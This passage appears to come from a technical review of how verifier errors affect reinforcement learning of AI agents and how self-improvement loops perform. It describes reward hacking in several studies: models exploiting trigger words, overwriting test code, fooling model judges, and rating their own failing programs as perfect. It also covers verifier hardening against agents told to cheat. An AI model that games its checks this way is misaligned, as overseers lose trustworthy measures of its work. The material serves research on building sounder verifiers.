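GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 have almost the same average pass rate. Astra tends either to pass a task every time or never to pass it, while Kimi-K3 can do nearly all the tasks but rarely does one reliably. The last column counts tasks directly. The researchers also publish a smoother estimate, which raises each task's pass rate to the 20th power:

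estimated chance of 20 successes = (c / 20)²⁰

Here c is the number of successes in 20 attempts. A task with 19 successes contributes 0.36 to this estimate but nothing to the direct count, so published figures for the same model can differ. The estimate for GPT-5.4 is 30.6%.

The right measure depends on how people will use the agent. If a programmer can run an agent several times on a copy of the code and keep whichever version passes a trustworthy test, the agent only has to succeed once. One success in several attempts is little use to an airline, because each failed attempt may cancel a real trip.

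An agent that passes a task only sometimes is also promising to train, because it can learn from its successful attempts. The Microsoft researchers trained Qwen3.8-27B on other ThinkingBox tasks, using only the final pass or fail as the reward. Its average pass rate on the 507 test tasks rose from 51.7% to 60.8%, and Kundu and Milletari report that the number of tasks it passed in all 20 attempts rose from 38 to 107. In the hotel task, the model had changed the room without approval in 15 of 20 attempts before training, but afterwards it left the booking and its payments unchanged every time.

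## What wrong verdicts do to training

A verifier that rarely makes mistakes can still fill a training set with failures if the task is hard. Let s be the share of attempts that truly succeed. The verifier's true positive rate, TPR, is the share of successful attempts that it accepts, and its false positive rate, FPR, is the share of failed attempts that it accepts. The share of accepted attempts that are correct is then

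TPR × s / [TPR × s + FPR × (1 − s)]

Suppose the airline verifier accepts every successful attempt and 5% of failed ones.

| Attempts that truly succeed | Accepted attempts that are correct |
|---|---|
| 50% | 95% |
| 20% | 83% |
| 5% | 51% |
| 1% | 17% |

If the agent succeeds 5% of the time, 1,000 attempts contain 50 successes and 950 failures. The verifier accepts all 50 successes and about 48 of the failures, so only 51% of the accepted attempts are correct. To bring that share back to 95%, the verifier's false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.3%. Retrying until an attempt passes doesn't help, because the first accepted attempt still has only a 51% chance of being correct. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) calls the incorrect share of accepted attempts the hacked share, and defines reward hacking as a rising pass rate with a falling rate of true success.

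A verifier may also make more errors as the work gets harder. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, cites a verifier that works without reference answers. As the model being checked grew stronger, the share of wrong answers the verifier rejected fell from 68% to 17%. The verifier also rejected 49% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems, compared with 0.6% for the easiest quarter.

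A training set that is only half correct can still be useful. In terms of odds, the formula becomes

odds of success among accepted attempts = (TPR / FPR) × odds of success among all attempts

With the airline verifier, each round of filtering multiplies the odds of success by 20. A model that copied the accepted attempts perfectly would go from a 5% success rate to 51% in one round and to 95% in the next. But this works only if the verifier's mistakes have no pattern for the model to copy. If the verifier accepts every attempt that ends politely, for example, the model will learn to end politely and the false positive rate will rise.

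### Random errors

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) separates two kinds of verifier error. A random error depends only on whether the attempt really succeeded, so its rate stays the same throughout training. For example, a verifier makes random errors if it gives the wrong verdict whenever its database connection happens to drop. A systematic error depends on some property of the task or the attempt, and a model may learn to trigger or avoid it. A verifier makes this kind of error if it always accepts a cancellation made without the customer's consent.

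Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, work out what random errors do to GRPO. If p is the model's probability of failing a task, training changes it at the rate

dp/dt = −η (J / σ) p² (1 − p)², where J = TPR − FPR

Here η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. If J is positive, failures become rarer. If J is zero, the model drifts without improving, and if J is negative, training makes it worse.

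The airline verifier has a J of 0.95, so the theory predicts that the agent will learn even from tasks it solves 5% of the time. GRPO learns from rejections as well as acceptances, and the verifier rejects 95% of failures and no successes. Over many groups, successful behaviour therefore becomes more likely, even though in about 40% of the groups of eight that contain an accepted attempt, every accepted attempt would be a failure. Rad and colleagues conclude that random errors change how fast the agent learns but not whether it learns, as long as J is positive. At a J of 0.5, training should need roughly twice as many steps to reach the same point.

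They tested this by training Qwen2.5-3B on about 10,000 Python problems and randomly changing the verdicts. The model started at about 12.8% accuracy on separate validation problems. The table gives averages over five runs of 1,410 steps.

| False positive rate | False negative rate | J | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
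| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 13.4% |
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.2% |

The two verifiers with a J of 0.3 had different effects, and σ helps explain why. On a problem the model solves 12.8% of the time, the verifier with only false negatives accepts about 4% of attempts, so σ is about 0.19. The verifier with only false positives accepts 74%, so σ is about 0.44. By the formula, training should start more than twice as fast with the first verifier. On hard tasks, a strict verifier is therefore better than a lenient one with the same J.

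The results support the claim about direction, but the runs were too short to show whether the noisy ones would catch up. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* presents evidence that they would not. When models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters were trained on school-level maths with random errors in the verdicts, the gap in accuracy persisted even as the number of rollouts per problem increased.

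Tolerance of wrong verdicts also varies between models. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on a maths benchmark after training with reversed rewards on 40% of questions, compared with 75.9% after clean training. In the same study, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when rewards were reversed on 30% of questions, although J was still 0.4.

Some earlier reports that training tolerates wrong verdicts were also mistaken. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, found that training data described as entirely wrong contained correct answers. According to Gupta and Joshi, training on answers that were actually all wrong lowered the score on the same maths benchmark by 9 points. The sign of J is therefore a useful warning, but a positive J doesn't guarantee a good result.

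### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

Egashira and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B to add and subtract decimal numbers. A program can compute each answer exactly, so they could add one fault at a time to the verifier and still measure each model's true accuracy.

| Fault in the verifier | What happened to true accuracy |
|---|---|
| Randomly accepts 20% of wrong answers, or rejects 50% of correct ones | Rose more slowly, usually to a similar level |
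| Rejects correct answers in one common format | Rose more slowly, to a similar level |
| Rejects correct answers written in English | Rose much more slowly |
| Accepts answers close to the correct one | Levelled off too low |
| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | Levelled off too low |
| Accepts any response containing "python" | Fell almost to zero |

Systematic false negatives did surprisingly little lasting damage. The verifier rejected correct answers written in English, which at first meant almost all correct answers, but Qwen learned to reply in Chinese and then improved at arithmetic. An agent can't always find a way around the verifier. For instance, if an airline verifier rejected every correct refund, the agent could never learn to give one.

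The two trigger words had different effects because different behaviour came with them. Gupta and Joshi report final accuracy of 64.3% with "Certainly" and 0.6% with "python", compared with 85.6% after clean training. The model put "Certainly" in front of its usual reasoning, but with "python" it wrote code it could not run and made up the output.

Egashira and colleagues measure this difference with a quantity called conditional advantage:

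C(t) = average true advantage of the attempts that contain pattern t

The true advantage is the GRPO advantage that an attempt would get from a perfect verifier. If C is positive, attempts with the pattern are better than average, and rewarding the pattern usually stalls progress because nearly every attempt soon passes, and identical rewards within a group give no training signal. If C is negative and the pattern is already common, the model unlearns the task. A rare pattern with a negative C tends to disappear before it does much harm.

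If a verifier in the airline environment accepted every attempt that included a reservation lookup, it would reward a habit that good attempts share. If it instead accepted every attempt that finished within three turns, it would probably reward skipping the checks.

A verifier's initial error rate doesn't predict which of these outcomes will follow. In one experiment, the researchers restricted the wrong answers the verifier accepted to those on one side of the correct answer. This lowered the initial error rate but made the result worse, especially for OLMo. They attribute this to one-sided errors pushing the model to guess consistently too high or too low.

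The effect also depends on how many tasks share the fault. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) describes how training can still make a response less likely when the verifier wrongly accepts it on one prompt, if the verifier rejects it on others. A wrong response that passes on many prompts is reinforced on each of them. One loophole in a shared template may therefore matter more than many unrelated mistakes in individual tasks.

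### Test suites with natural gaps

The faults in the experiments above were deliberate. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, studied the effects of faults already present in MBPP, a widely used set of Python problems. MBPP has about three tests per problem, and an extended version, MBPP+, has about 105. Zhang trained two copies of each model on the same 250 problems, rewarding one with the original tests and the other with the extra tests. For the main model, Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct, each copy had five runs of 400 GRPO steps. Zhang fixed the main comparisons and decision rules before collecting the data.

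The original tests inflated the training reward by 8.4 percentage points, but the model trained with the extra tests was only 0.2 points better on held-out problems, with an upper bound of 0.75 points at 95% confidence. Zhang had decided in advance to treat a difference under 1.5 points as no meaningful loss.

The wrong programs that earned rewards were mostly specific to their problems. False positives were as common at the start of training as later, and the untrained model already produced the same wrong outputs. Training seems to have kept rewarding existing mistakes without teaching the model a general way to exploit the tests. This fits the explanation in *Wrong the Same Way*, though Zhang didn't test it directly.

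Zhang examined all 2,821 apparent false positives that earned rewards and judged about 48% to be real bugs. The rest included disputes over what a problem required and faults in the extra tests. In two other model families, the shares of real bugs were 45% and 63%.

Builders can find most of these gaps before training with little compute. Zhang sampled 16 solutions per problem from the untrained model and counted those that passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. The resulting score predicted well which problems would give false rewards (rank correlation 0.80). It doesn't predict how much those rewards harm training, and here the harm was close to zero.

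Gupta and Joshi reconcile these results by arguing that the structure of errors matters more than their rate. Zhang's false positives were tied to particular problems, while Egashira's harmful triggers worked on every problem. The review also cites natural verifiers with widely shared faults. Training against one model judge collapsed in 5 of 10 runs, mostly because the judge accepted empty answers. Zhang's models had at most 1.5 billion parameters, and larger models or longer training might expose shared weaknesses that Zhang's runs did not.

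### Evidence from agents

All these training experiments ask for a single answer or program, not a sequence of tool calls. An agent has more ways to cause a wrong verdict, because it can change files, records and sometimes the software that checks its work. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which models could overwrite the software that tested their code. Reinforcement learning alone led to hacking in two of eight cases, where it peaked at 80% to 90% of rollouts. Models therefore don't always learn to exploit an available loophole, but when they do, they can come to use it in most rollouts.

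The most direct test with agents is *Dose–response of verifier flaws in synthetic agentic RL environments*, a 2026 conference submission. According to Abrich, making half of the training verifiers too permissive lowered the agent's true capability by 7 percentage points. This loss is much larger than the one in Zhang's experiment, but here the errors were deliberate and affected many more tasks.

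*Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* (2026) suggests that faults already present in training environments also do harm. An 8-billion-parameter agent trained on a random sample of 3,500 terminal environments did clearly worse on average than one trained on a filtered set. The unfiltered environments had faults that could pass bad work or fail good work, including leaked answers, missing checks and wrong reference answers. Filtering also changes the mixture of tasks, so better verifiers may not explain the whole difference.

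Froger and colleagues saw an agent learn to exploit an early version of the Gaia2 verifier. In search tasks that required only one change, the agent began submitting increasingly complex code instead of a proper result, and the verifier's model judge accepted it. A general check on output style stopped this. In the Qwen team's coding experiments, a monitor on the agent's behaviour had a similar effect.

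Some false positives give the agent no reason to change. Abrich points out that training would neither push an agent towards sending the duplicate payment requests in AppWorld nor correct one that already did, because they earn full reward. The same holds for an airline agent that cancels a trip without consent. But if asking for consent adds a turn in which something can go wrong, skipping it could earn slightly more on average.

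### When the agent writes its own tests

An agent that misunderstands a task is likely to repeat the mistake in any verifier it writes for that task. Suppose it misreads the airline's 24-hour rule in 20% of its programs. If an independent tester makes the same mistake equally often, the program and the test will both be wrong in only 4% of cases. If the agent writes both from the same reading, both will be wrong in close to 20%. This happened in Shen and colleagues' terminal task, where the solution and the tests shared an unstated field name.

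*Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents* (Guo, Cao and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that improve a program without changing the model's parameters. Over ten rounds, each agent rewrote a program that plays an Atari game, along with the program's tests. The researchers measured the program's real score separately and never showed it to the agent.

The agents' own tests almost always gave favorable results. GPT-5.5 gave its final programs a perfect score of 1.00 in all five games. But its Pong program scored −21 in the game, slightly worse than random play, and its Seaquest program scored 0, compared with 68 for random play. None of the seven models reached the human reference score in any game.

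The researchers then tried several ways of deciding whether to keep each new version. Allowing agents only to strengthen their tests did not reliably help, and neither did requiring a program to beat a trivial one. Their own method, called SEAL, runs the new and old programs on hidden games. It keeps the new version if

c ≥ b − max(δ, ρ|b|)

where c is the new program's score, b is the old one's, and δ and ρ set how much decline to tolerate. The agent learns only whether SEAL accepted the change. If it didn't, both the program and its tests return to their previous state.

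The table gives average real scores in the game Breakout over three runs. Random play scores 1.7 and the human reference is 30.5.

| Model | No protection | Rollback based on own tests | SEAL | SEAL with scores revealed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.0 | 6.8 | 14.4 | 14.4 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 7.9 | 13.4 | 30.0 | 28.0 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 5.6 | 12.8 | 13.5 | 11.4 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 19.1 | 7.6 | 35.1 | 12.7 |
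| Kimi-K2.5 | 5.4 | Ran out of time | 20.9 | 17.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 7.4 | 7.2 | 15.2 | 8.3 |

SEAL improved every model's average, but the runs varied widely, with Doubao's scores spanning about 52 points. For MiniMax, rollback based on its own tests worked almost as well, so part of the benefit can come from being able to undo changes. Revealing the hidden scores did not help any model and was much worse for two, perhaps because those agents began to optimize for the audit.

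Guo and colleagues also prove a limit on what an agent can judge from evidence it produced. Let α be the chance of rejecting a change that does no harm and β the chance of accepting one that does. Then

α + β ≥ 1 − TV

TV measures how much the distribution of visible evidence differs between the two cases, from 0 for identical to 1 for completely different. If TV is 0.1, at least one of the error rates must be 45% or higher, however carefully the agent reasons. An agent's own tests can still be useful. For example, running a program can expose a crash that its author didn't expect, and in that case TV is large.

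This may explain why Zhou and colleagues' self-written verifiers did improve an agent. In their setup, the tools and databases came from outside, and the agent couldn't rewrite its tests after seeing how it had done.

### Whether reward hacking spreads to other behaviour

A model that learns to cheat on its training tasks might also behave worse elsewhere. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported evidence of this in *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (November 2025). One finding, as Abrich summarises it, is that models trained on production environments learn to hack rewards once they know how. Zhang cites the paper as showing that learned hacking can also generalise to broad misalignment, meaning harmful or deceptive behaviour well beyond the original tasks.

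*School of Reward Hacks* (Taylor, Chua and colleagues, 2025) had already reported that training models to hack harmless tasks could make them misaligned in other ways. People who build environments have since taken up this concern. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (Zeng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) cites an August 2026 statement by Anthropic for the claim that hackable environments contribute disproportionately to misalignment.

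Some false positives may not cause misalignment. Zhang argues that the misalignment in Anthropic's experiments depends on a sense of cheating, which is absent when a test suite has ordinary gaps. A faulty program can pass an incomplete test suite without any attempt to cheat. This is plausible, but Zhang did not test for misalignment.

A model may also keep the ability to hack after the reward for hacking is removed. Zhang cites an experiment by Beigi and colleagues in which the rate of hacking fell to 3% under an accurate reward, but the model kept that ability. A low rate of hacking in later tests therefore doesn't prove that training has undone what the model learned.

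### Better, repeated and occasional checks

A more accurate judge reduces reward hacking but doesn't eliminate it. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), either GPT-4o-mini or GPT-OSS-120B supplied the rewards for models trained on medical and science questions. GPT-4o-mini agreed with a panel of stronger judges on 76% to 82% of verdicts, and GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92%. Training with GPT-OSS-120B led to less hacking, but throughout training the panel still found that the model hadn't met some of the criteria it had newly earned credit for.

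Repeating a check helps if the repetitions fail independently. If three checks each accept 5% of failures, a majority of them will do so only 0.7% of the time. For the agent that succeeds in 5% of its attempts, the correct share of accepted attempts would rise from 51% to 88%. Lu (2026), in *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI*, proves a general version. If each independent run of a verifier is right at least two thirds of the time, the majority of N runs is wrong with probability at most

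e^(−N/18)

This guarantees an error rate below 5% with 55 runs. Lu notes that calls to a model judge don't meet the condition if their errors are correlated. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that nine leading models, used together as judges, amount to only about two independent votes. Rerunning an ordinary test suite won't catch a systematic error, because the same wrong program will pass every time.

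Egashira and colleagues tried using a perfect verifier for only some of the training steps. When the faulty verifier alone made accuracy level off, using the perfect one in every tenth step mostly restored progress. When the faulty verifier made accuracy collapse, using the perfect one in every tenth step only delayed the collapse, and preventing it required using the perfect one in every second step. In most cases the models kept the trigger and combined it with correct reasoning, so occasional perfect checks can protect accuracy without removing the trigger.

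### Hardening verifiers against stronger agents

Zeng and colleagues tested whether a weaker model can repair verifiers well enough to stop stronger models from exploiting them. They first told three leading models to find shortcuts without showing them the verifiers' code. The models found at least one shortcut in 409 of 1,860 terminal tasks (22%).

The repair process first gives the agent and the verifier separate workspaces, and the system copies only the expected output from the agent's to the verifier's. For up to 15 rounds, a model then reads the verifier's code, tries to pass without doing the task, and repairs any weakness this reveals. The system accepts a repair only if a review finds that it preserves the task's requirements, known legitimate solutions still pass, and a fresh agent can still solve the task.

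GPT-5.6-Luna repaired 102 tasks from Terminal-Bench, and three stronger models tested the results. The table gives the percentage of attempts that succeeded before any changes, after separation alone, and after the full process.

| Tested model | Attacks without the verifier's code | Attacks with the verifier's code | Legitimate attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 43.5 → 19.9 → 7.8 | 82.4 → 89.9 → 49.3 | 90.5 → 91.2 → 92.5 |
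| Claude Opus 5 | 69.9 → 30.1 → 12.1 | 99.3 → 96.1 → 63.1 | 93.1 → 94.4 → 91.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23.2 → 19.9 → 8.2 | 83.3 → 78.4 → 40.2 | 80.7 → 81.4 → 79.1 |

Separation alone blocked many attacks by models that couldn't see the verifier's code, but did little against those that could. The repair rounds helped in both cases, mostly early on. For Claude Opus 5 with access to the code, the attack success rate fell from 96.1% to 76.8% in the first two rounds, then to 63.1% over the next 13.

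Legitimate success fell more on SETA, Shen and colleagues' collection of generated terminal tasks. Opus 5's success without the verifier's code fell from 90.1% to 35.1%. Its legitimate success rate fell from 95.3% to 90.3%, and Gemini's fell by 8 points. The researchers counted legitimate success by reward alone, so some of the lost successes may have been false positives that the repaired verifiers now reject.

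The checks on each repair were essential, because it is easy to make a verifier harder to fool if it may also reject good work. Without the checks, Opus 5's attacks with access to the Terminal-Bench verifiers succeeded slightly less often, at 57.5%, but its legitimate success rate dropped to 71.2%.

The attack rates come from agents told to cheat, so they measure how well a verifier resists determined attempts, not how often an ordinary agent would try to cheat. Zeng and colleagues did not train agents on the repaired environments. They suggest continuing the repairs during training, since an improving agent may find weaknesses the original attacker missed.

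## Whether the gains continue and carry over to real work

Even with a sound verifier, a self-improvement loop can run out of things to teach an agent, or teach it skills that are useful only in the loop's own environments. Agents in published loops usually improve for several rounds, but the runs tend to be short, or the gains uneven or shrinking. In a few experiments, a system also became somewhat better at improving itself. Agents have become much better at paid work over the past year, but the published scores don't show how much of that progress came from self-improvement.

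### How scores change over rounds

*A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison, 2025) describes an agent that rewrote its own code 15 times. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents AIDE², which made 99 attempts to rewrite an agent that does machine-learning research. *MetaRSI / RSI2* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that can change its training data, harness and model. The table compares these loops with Agent0's proposer-solver training in mathematics.

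| Loop | Length | How the score changed |
|---|---|---|
| Self-Improving Coding Agent | 15 rewrites | From 17% to 53% on 50 SWE-bench Verified problems, with several drops |
| AIDE² | 99 proposed rewrites | From 0.703 to 0.778, in seven steps |
| MetaRSI | 5 rounds | A total gain of 26.2 points, with diminishing gains |
| Agent0 | 3 rounds | A rise of 3.1 points in mathematics between the first round and the third |

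The coding agent improved unevenly. It scored 38% after four rewrites, 27% after eight, 47% after nine, 27% after 13 and 53% after 14. With 50 problems, a score near 40% has a standard error of about 7 points, so many of the smaller changes could be chance. The 53% may also be partly luck, because it is the highest of 16 measurements on problems that helped decide which version to build on. But the last version scored 51%, so luck can't explain most of the rise.

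AIDE² keeps a rewrite only if its grade beats the best one so far, so the published curve can never fall. Some of its steps could come from noise. If 100 equally good agents received independent noisy grades, the best grade would rise about four times by luck alone, because the expected number of new records is

1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100 ≈ 4.2

AIDE² recorded seven, and two further runs recorded two and four. Four benchmarks that were not used to choose the rewrites provide better evidence. The agent from step 47 and the final agent, from step 85, both beat the original on all four. Each did better than the other on two, so the second half of the run brought no consistent improvement.

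Few studies collect this kind of evidence. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) reviewed 90 studies that describe their own systems as recursively self-improving. Of the 45 that claim that gains accumulate, 27 tested the system separately after individual rounds or at checkpoints. Only 20 of the 90 repeated the whole loop and tested the results.

### Why a curve flattens

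Gains may stop because the learner has exhausted its tasks. In the experiments with RLVE's problem generators, a model that had stopped improving on its original data improved again on new material. Changes to a harness can also stop helping. When Robeyns and colleagues tried their coding agent on competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions, it improved little. The o3-mini model inside it already scored 87% and 79% on the two tests, and the main agent often passed the question to that model. The researchers suspect that some added reasoning instructions interrupted the model's own reasoning. The small improvement fits the ceiling in Liu, Dong and colleagues' theory of repeated fine-tuning.

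When a verifier is limited, its scores can keep rising while real performance stays flat. Chen and colleagues cite a self-play study where the judge accepted more and more of the model's answers but the answers' accuracy did not change, and a robotics study where changes kept passing their tests but the robot never completed the target task. More tasks wouldn't help in either case unless the check also improved. Researchers need both the loop's own score and an independent score from the same rounds to recognise this problem, but only 10 of the 90 studies report both.

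Loss of variety can stop progress even when the verifier is accurate and there is more to learn. SPADE's repetitive proposer was one example, and the same can happen to a collection of agents. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that rewrite both how they solve tasks and how they create new versions of themselves. An archive keeps earlier versions, so a later one can build on any of them. On a test of predicting which papers a conference would accept, the median final score was 71% with the archive, but the median stayed at zero when each new agent replaced the last.

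These causes can occur together, so a flat curve alone doesn't show which are present. Researchers can add harder tasks, replace the verifier or restore discarded variety, and compare the results. If none of these helps, the model or the training method may be the limit.

### Practising single revisions

Exploratory Iteration was designed for agents that revise an answer repeatedly. A designer could train a model on long chains of revisions, but that requires choosing a maximum length in advance and paying to generate the whole chain. Jiang, Lupu and Bachrach (2025), in *Bootstrapping Task Spaces for Self-Improvement*, instead train on one revision at a time:

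1. The model makes several attempts from the same starting point, which may be a new task or an earlier answer.
2. The algorithm stores some of the resulting answers as possible starting points.
3. It favours starting points linked to attempts with varied rewards.
4. The model revises a chosen answer once, and the result can become another starting point.

A chain of revisions can therefore grow over the course of training even though each rollout adds only one. The reward for a revision is

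r = max(0, (q′ − q) / Δ)

where q and q′ are the quality of the answer before and after the revision, and Δ is the largest improvement still possible. A revision that makes the answer worse earns zero. To preserve variety, the full method sometimes asks for a substantially different answer and gives more weight to unusual successes.

The researchers tested models with 3 to 7 billion parameters on new tasks. The table gives scores in per cent after repeated revision, with the change due to revision in brackets.

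| Training | Competition mathematics | Tool use | Machine-learning competitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.4 (−0.4) | 60.5 (+0.1) | 4.2 (+2.4) |
| GRPO | 18.7 (+1.1) | 73.5 (−0.5) | 48.0 (+9.1) |
| GRPO, favouring tasks with varied rewards | 18.8 (+0.9) | 75.4 (+1.0) | 53.0 (+11.9) |
| Full Exploratory Iteration | 20.4 (+2.0) | 76.4 (+1.2) | 58.6 (+8.4) |

On most of the mathematics tests, the model was still correcting more answers than it spoiled after 16 revisions, although the average chain in training had fewer than two. However, the total gain from revision was only two percentage points. In the machine-learning competitions, Exploratory Iteration beat GRPO by 10.6 points, all from better first answers. Revision added slightly less than it did after GRPO training.

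The variety of starting points may explain those better first answers. Favouring tasks with varied rewards made the model repeat a small set of them, and storing its revisions as well restored much of the lost variety. Training on related tasks can also make a hard one learnable. A 7-billion-parameter model made no progress when trained on one competition alone but learned it when two others were added to the training set.

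This method lets a model usefully work on one answer for longer. The model's parameters don't change while it revises, so the extra revisions don't improve its performance on the next task.

### Agents that rewrite their own harness

The Self-Improving Coding Agent is an early example of an agent that edits the software it runs on. In each round, the best version so far reads the records of earlier versions, picks an improvement and implements it. The best version is the one with the highest combined score, in which benchmark results count for half and cost and speed for a quarter each. The agent began with a tool that could only overwrite whole files, and soon wrote tools for editing parts of them. It later wrote a tool that finds where a program defines a name. The underlying models did not change. The 15 rounds cost about $7,000.

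The Darwin Gödel Machine, also from 2025, keeps an archive of coding agents that modify their own code. According to Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, it raised its score on Polyglot, a set of programming tasks, from 14.2% to 30.7%. Its designers expected that getting better at coding would also make it better at modifying itself. But the agent couldn't edit the procedure that decided what each modification should address. Hyperagents can edit this procedure too. They started lower on Polyglot, at 8.4%, and reached 26.7%, so making more of the system editable brought no clear advantage in programming.

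*Self-Harness* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a more controlled loop. A model attempts a set of tasks, and the system groups its failures by cause. The same model, running in its current harness, then proposes several small changes to that harness, each aimed at one cause. The system tests every proposal on those tasks and on a second set whose trajectories the model never sees. It keeps a change only if the number of passes rises on at least one set and falls on neither.

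The table shows pass rates on the second set, in per cent, before and after the loop.

| Model | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | SWE-bench Verified | AppWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 40.5 → 61.9 | 34.8 → 40.9 | 45.6 → 55.0 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 23.8 → 38.1 | 18.2 → 39.4 | 20.0 → 44.4 |
| GLM-5 | 42.9 → 57.1 | 48.5 → 50.0 | 41.1 → 77.8 |

Many of the changes were simple. MiniMax M2.5 added an instruction to create the required output file early and a warning, after 50 tool messages, that the agent might be stuck. Qwen3.5 added a rule against repeating a failed command unchanged.

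The loop used scores on the second set to accept changes, so the set is not a fully independent test, and improvements on it are partly a result of selection. Some are also very small. GLM-5's gain on SWE-bench Verified, for example, is one more success in 66 attempts. The loop also started from a deliberately minimal harness, so an engineer might have made some of the changes anyway.

### Whether the improver itself improves

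In all three systems, later versions help produce their successors. That makes recursive self-improvement possible, but a rising score can't show that it has happened. Suppose one improver raises an airline agent's pass rate from 40% to 50%, and a revised improver then raises it from 50% to 65%. The second gain is larger, but the original improver might have achieved it too, because the agent now succeeds often enough to learn from more tasks.

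Running the original and revised improvers from the same start with the same budget would settle whether the revised one is better. It must produce a larger gain on independent tasks, or an equal gain with fewer resources. To show that improvement is speeding up, researchers would have to repeat the test over several generations and find a growing advantage. Chen and colleagues found 26 studies that claim a better improver. Twenty-three report some related comparison, but only four compare an earlier and a later improver from the same start with the same budget. The later improver won in three of the four, and the fourth had mixed results.

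MetaRSI is one of the three successes. It has a policy for choosing and ordering changes to its data, harness and model, and can revise that policy between rounds. Starting from identical copies of the system, the revised policy added 7.2 points and the original added 4.9. Liu and colleagues report total gains over five rounds of 26.2 and 20.7 points respectively, with both sets of gains shrinking from round to round. The system got better at improving itself, but not fast enough to make up for further progress getting harder. The budgets also exclude the resources used to revise the policy, so the test doesn't show that improvement took fewer resources overall.

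AIDE² gave a less clear result. During its main run, the agent that proposed rewrites stayed the same, and only the agent it was rewriting changed. Srikanth and colleagues then compared one discovered agent with the original in the role of improver. After three runs of 50 steps each, the two average final grades were about 0.780 and 0.782. AIDE² therefore found a better research agent but did not show that this agent was better at improving others. They could not settle the question because of noise and the high cost of more runs.

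Other experiments measure how much progress is lost when the improver stays fixed. In *SelfSearch* (2026), each revised agent edits the next version. Using the original agent for every edit instead lowered the average success rate on SWE-bench Verified by 1.7 points with a GPT model and 2.9 with a DeepSeek model. Removing the records of earlier editing attempts lowered it by about as much (2.1 and 2.9 points), so keeping those records may matter as much as improving the editor.

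*Hyperagents* also moved agents from reviewing papers and designing rewards for robots to a new kind of task, building graders for olympiad mathematics. The original improver's median gain was zero after 50 attempts, while improvers that had practised on the earlier tasks made substantial gains. Chen, Zhu and Zheng don't count this as a strict comparison, because the agents' task-solving code moved along with the improver. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues report that the improver accounted for nearly all the benefit. However, the original grader scored zero, partly because its output was in the wrong format. The researchers say their results don't yet establish accelerating improvement.

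### Can agents improve training algorithms?

If an agent finds a better training algorithm, every model trained with that algorithm can benefit. *AI4AI-Bench* (Chi, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can find such improvements. Each of its ten tasks gives the agent a research project with a working algorithm, such as one for reinforcement learning or for removing unneeded parts of a network. The agent has four hours on one GPU to improve the code. The researchers then run the new code from the beginning for up to 12 hours and score the resulting model with an evaluator the agent never sees.

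On their scale, the project's original algorithm scores 0.1 and the best conceivable result scores 1. The average over 290 attempts was 0.166, and the best system, Claude Opus 5, averaged 0.250. The scale makes these scores look too low, because some of the best conceivable results are unattainable, such as predicting every word of a text with certainty. Of the 290 attempts, 124 did worse than the original algorithm or produced no usable model, a count that is easier to interpret than the average scores.

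Most agents adjusted settings such as the length of training. Among 263 submissions with identifiable changes, 122 altered how the model learns, for example through its objective or its data. These submissions scored 0.226 on average, compared with 0.126 for the others. Stronger systems made such changes more often, so the changes may not explain the whole difference. Such changes appeared in 8% of submissions at the lowest reasoning effort and 64% at the highest.

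Some of the best results came from abandoning self-improvement. In the task on reinforcement learning for agents, the original method was GRPO, but the submissions with perfect scores instead generated many game boards, labelled the best move at each step and trained the model to imitate those moves. This works well when a program can find the best move, but most office tasks have no such program.

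*AI4AI-Bench* tests the ability to design training algorithms, a skill that recursive self-improvement would need. The new algorithms train small models for fixed purposes, and those models don't design the next algorithm, so the benchmark doesn't compare earlier and later improvers.

### Finding solutions more often or accepting new ones

A higher pass rate can mean that an agent finds the same solutions more reliably, or that it can now complete tasks that were impossible before. Lu separates these cases by asking which tasks have any solution that a system's permissions and verifier would accept. If an airline agent has no tool for changing cabins, practice may help it find cancellable bookings faster, but it will never complete a task that requires an upgrade. Adding the tool makes such tasks possible, even if the agent doesn't yet use it well. In an intermediate case, a developer may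 make an optional permission the default. The agent can then do more without asking, but only what the rules already allowed.

Lu shows the difference with a program-repair experiment that uses no neural model. Each program combines eight true-or-false inputs through seven operators, each of which can be AND, OR or XOR, so there are 3⁷ = 2,187 possible programs. One search method tries them in order until the verifier accepts one. The other records each input on which an earlier candidate failed and skips any program that would fail on it.

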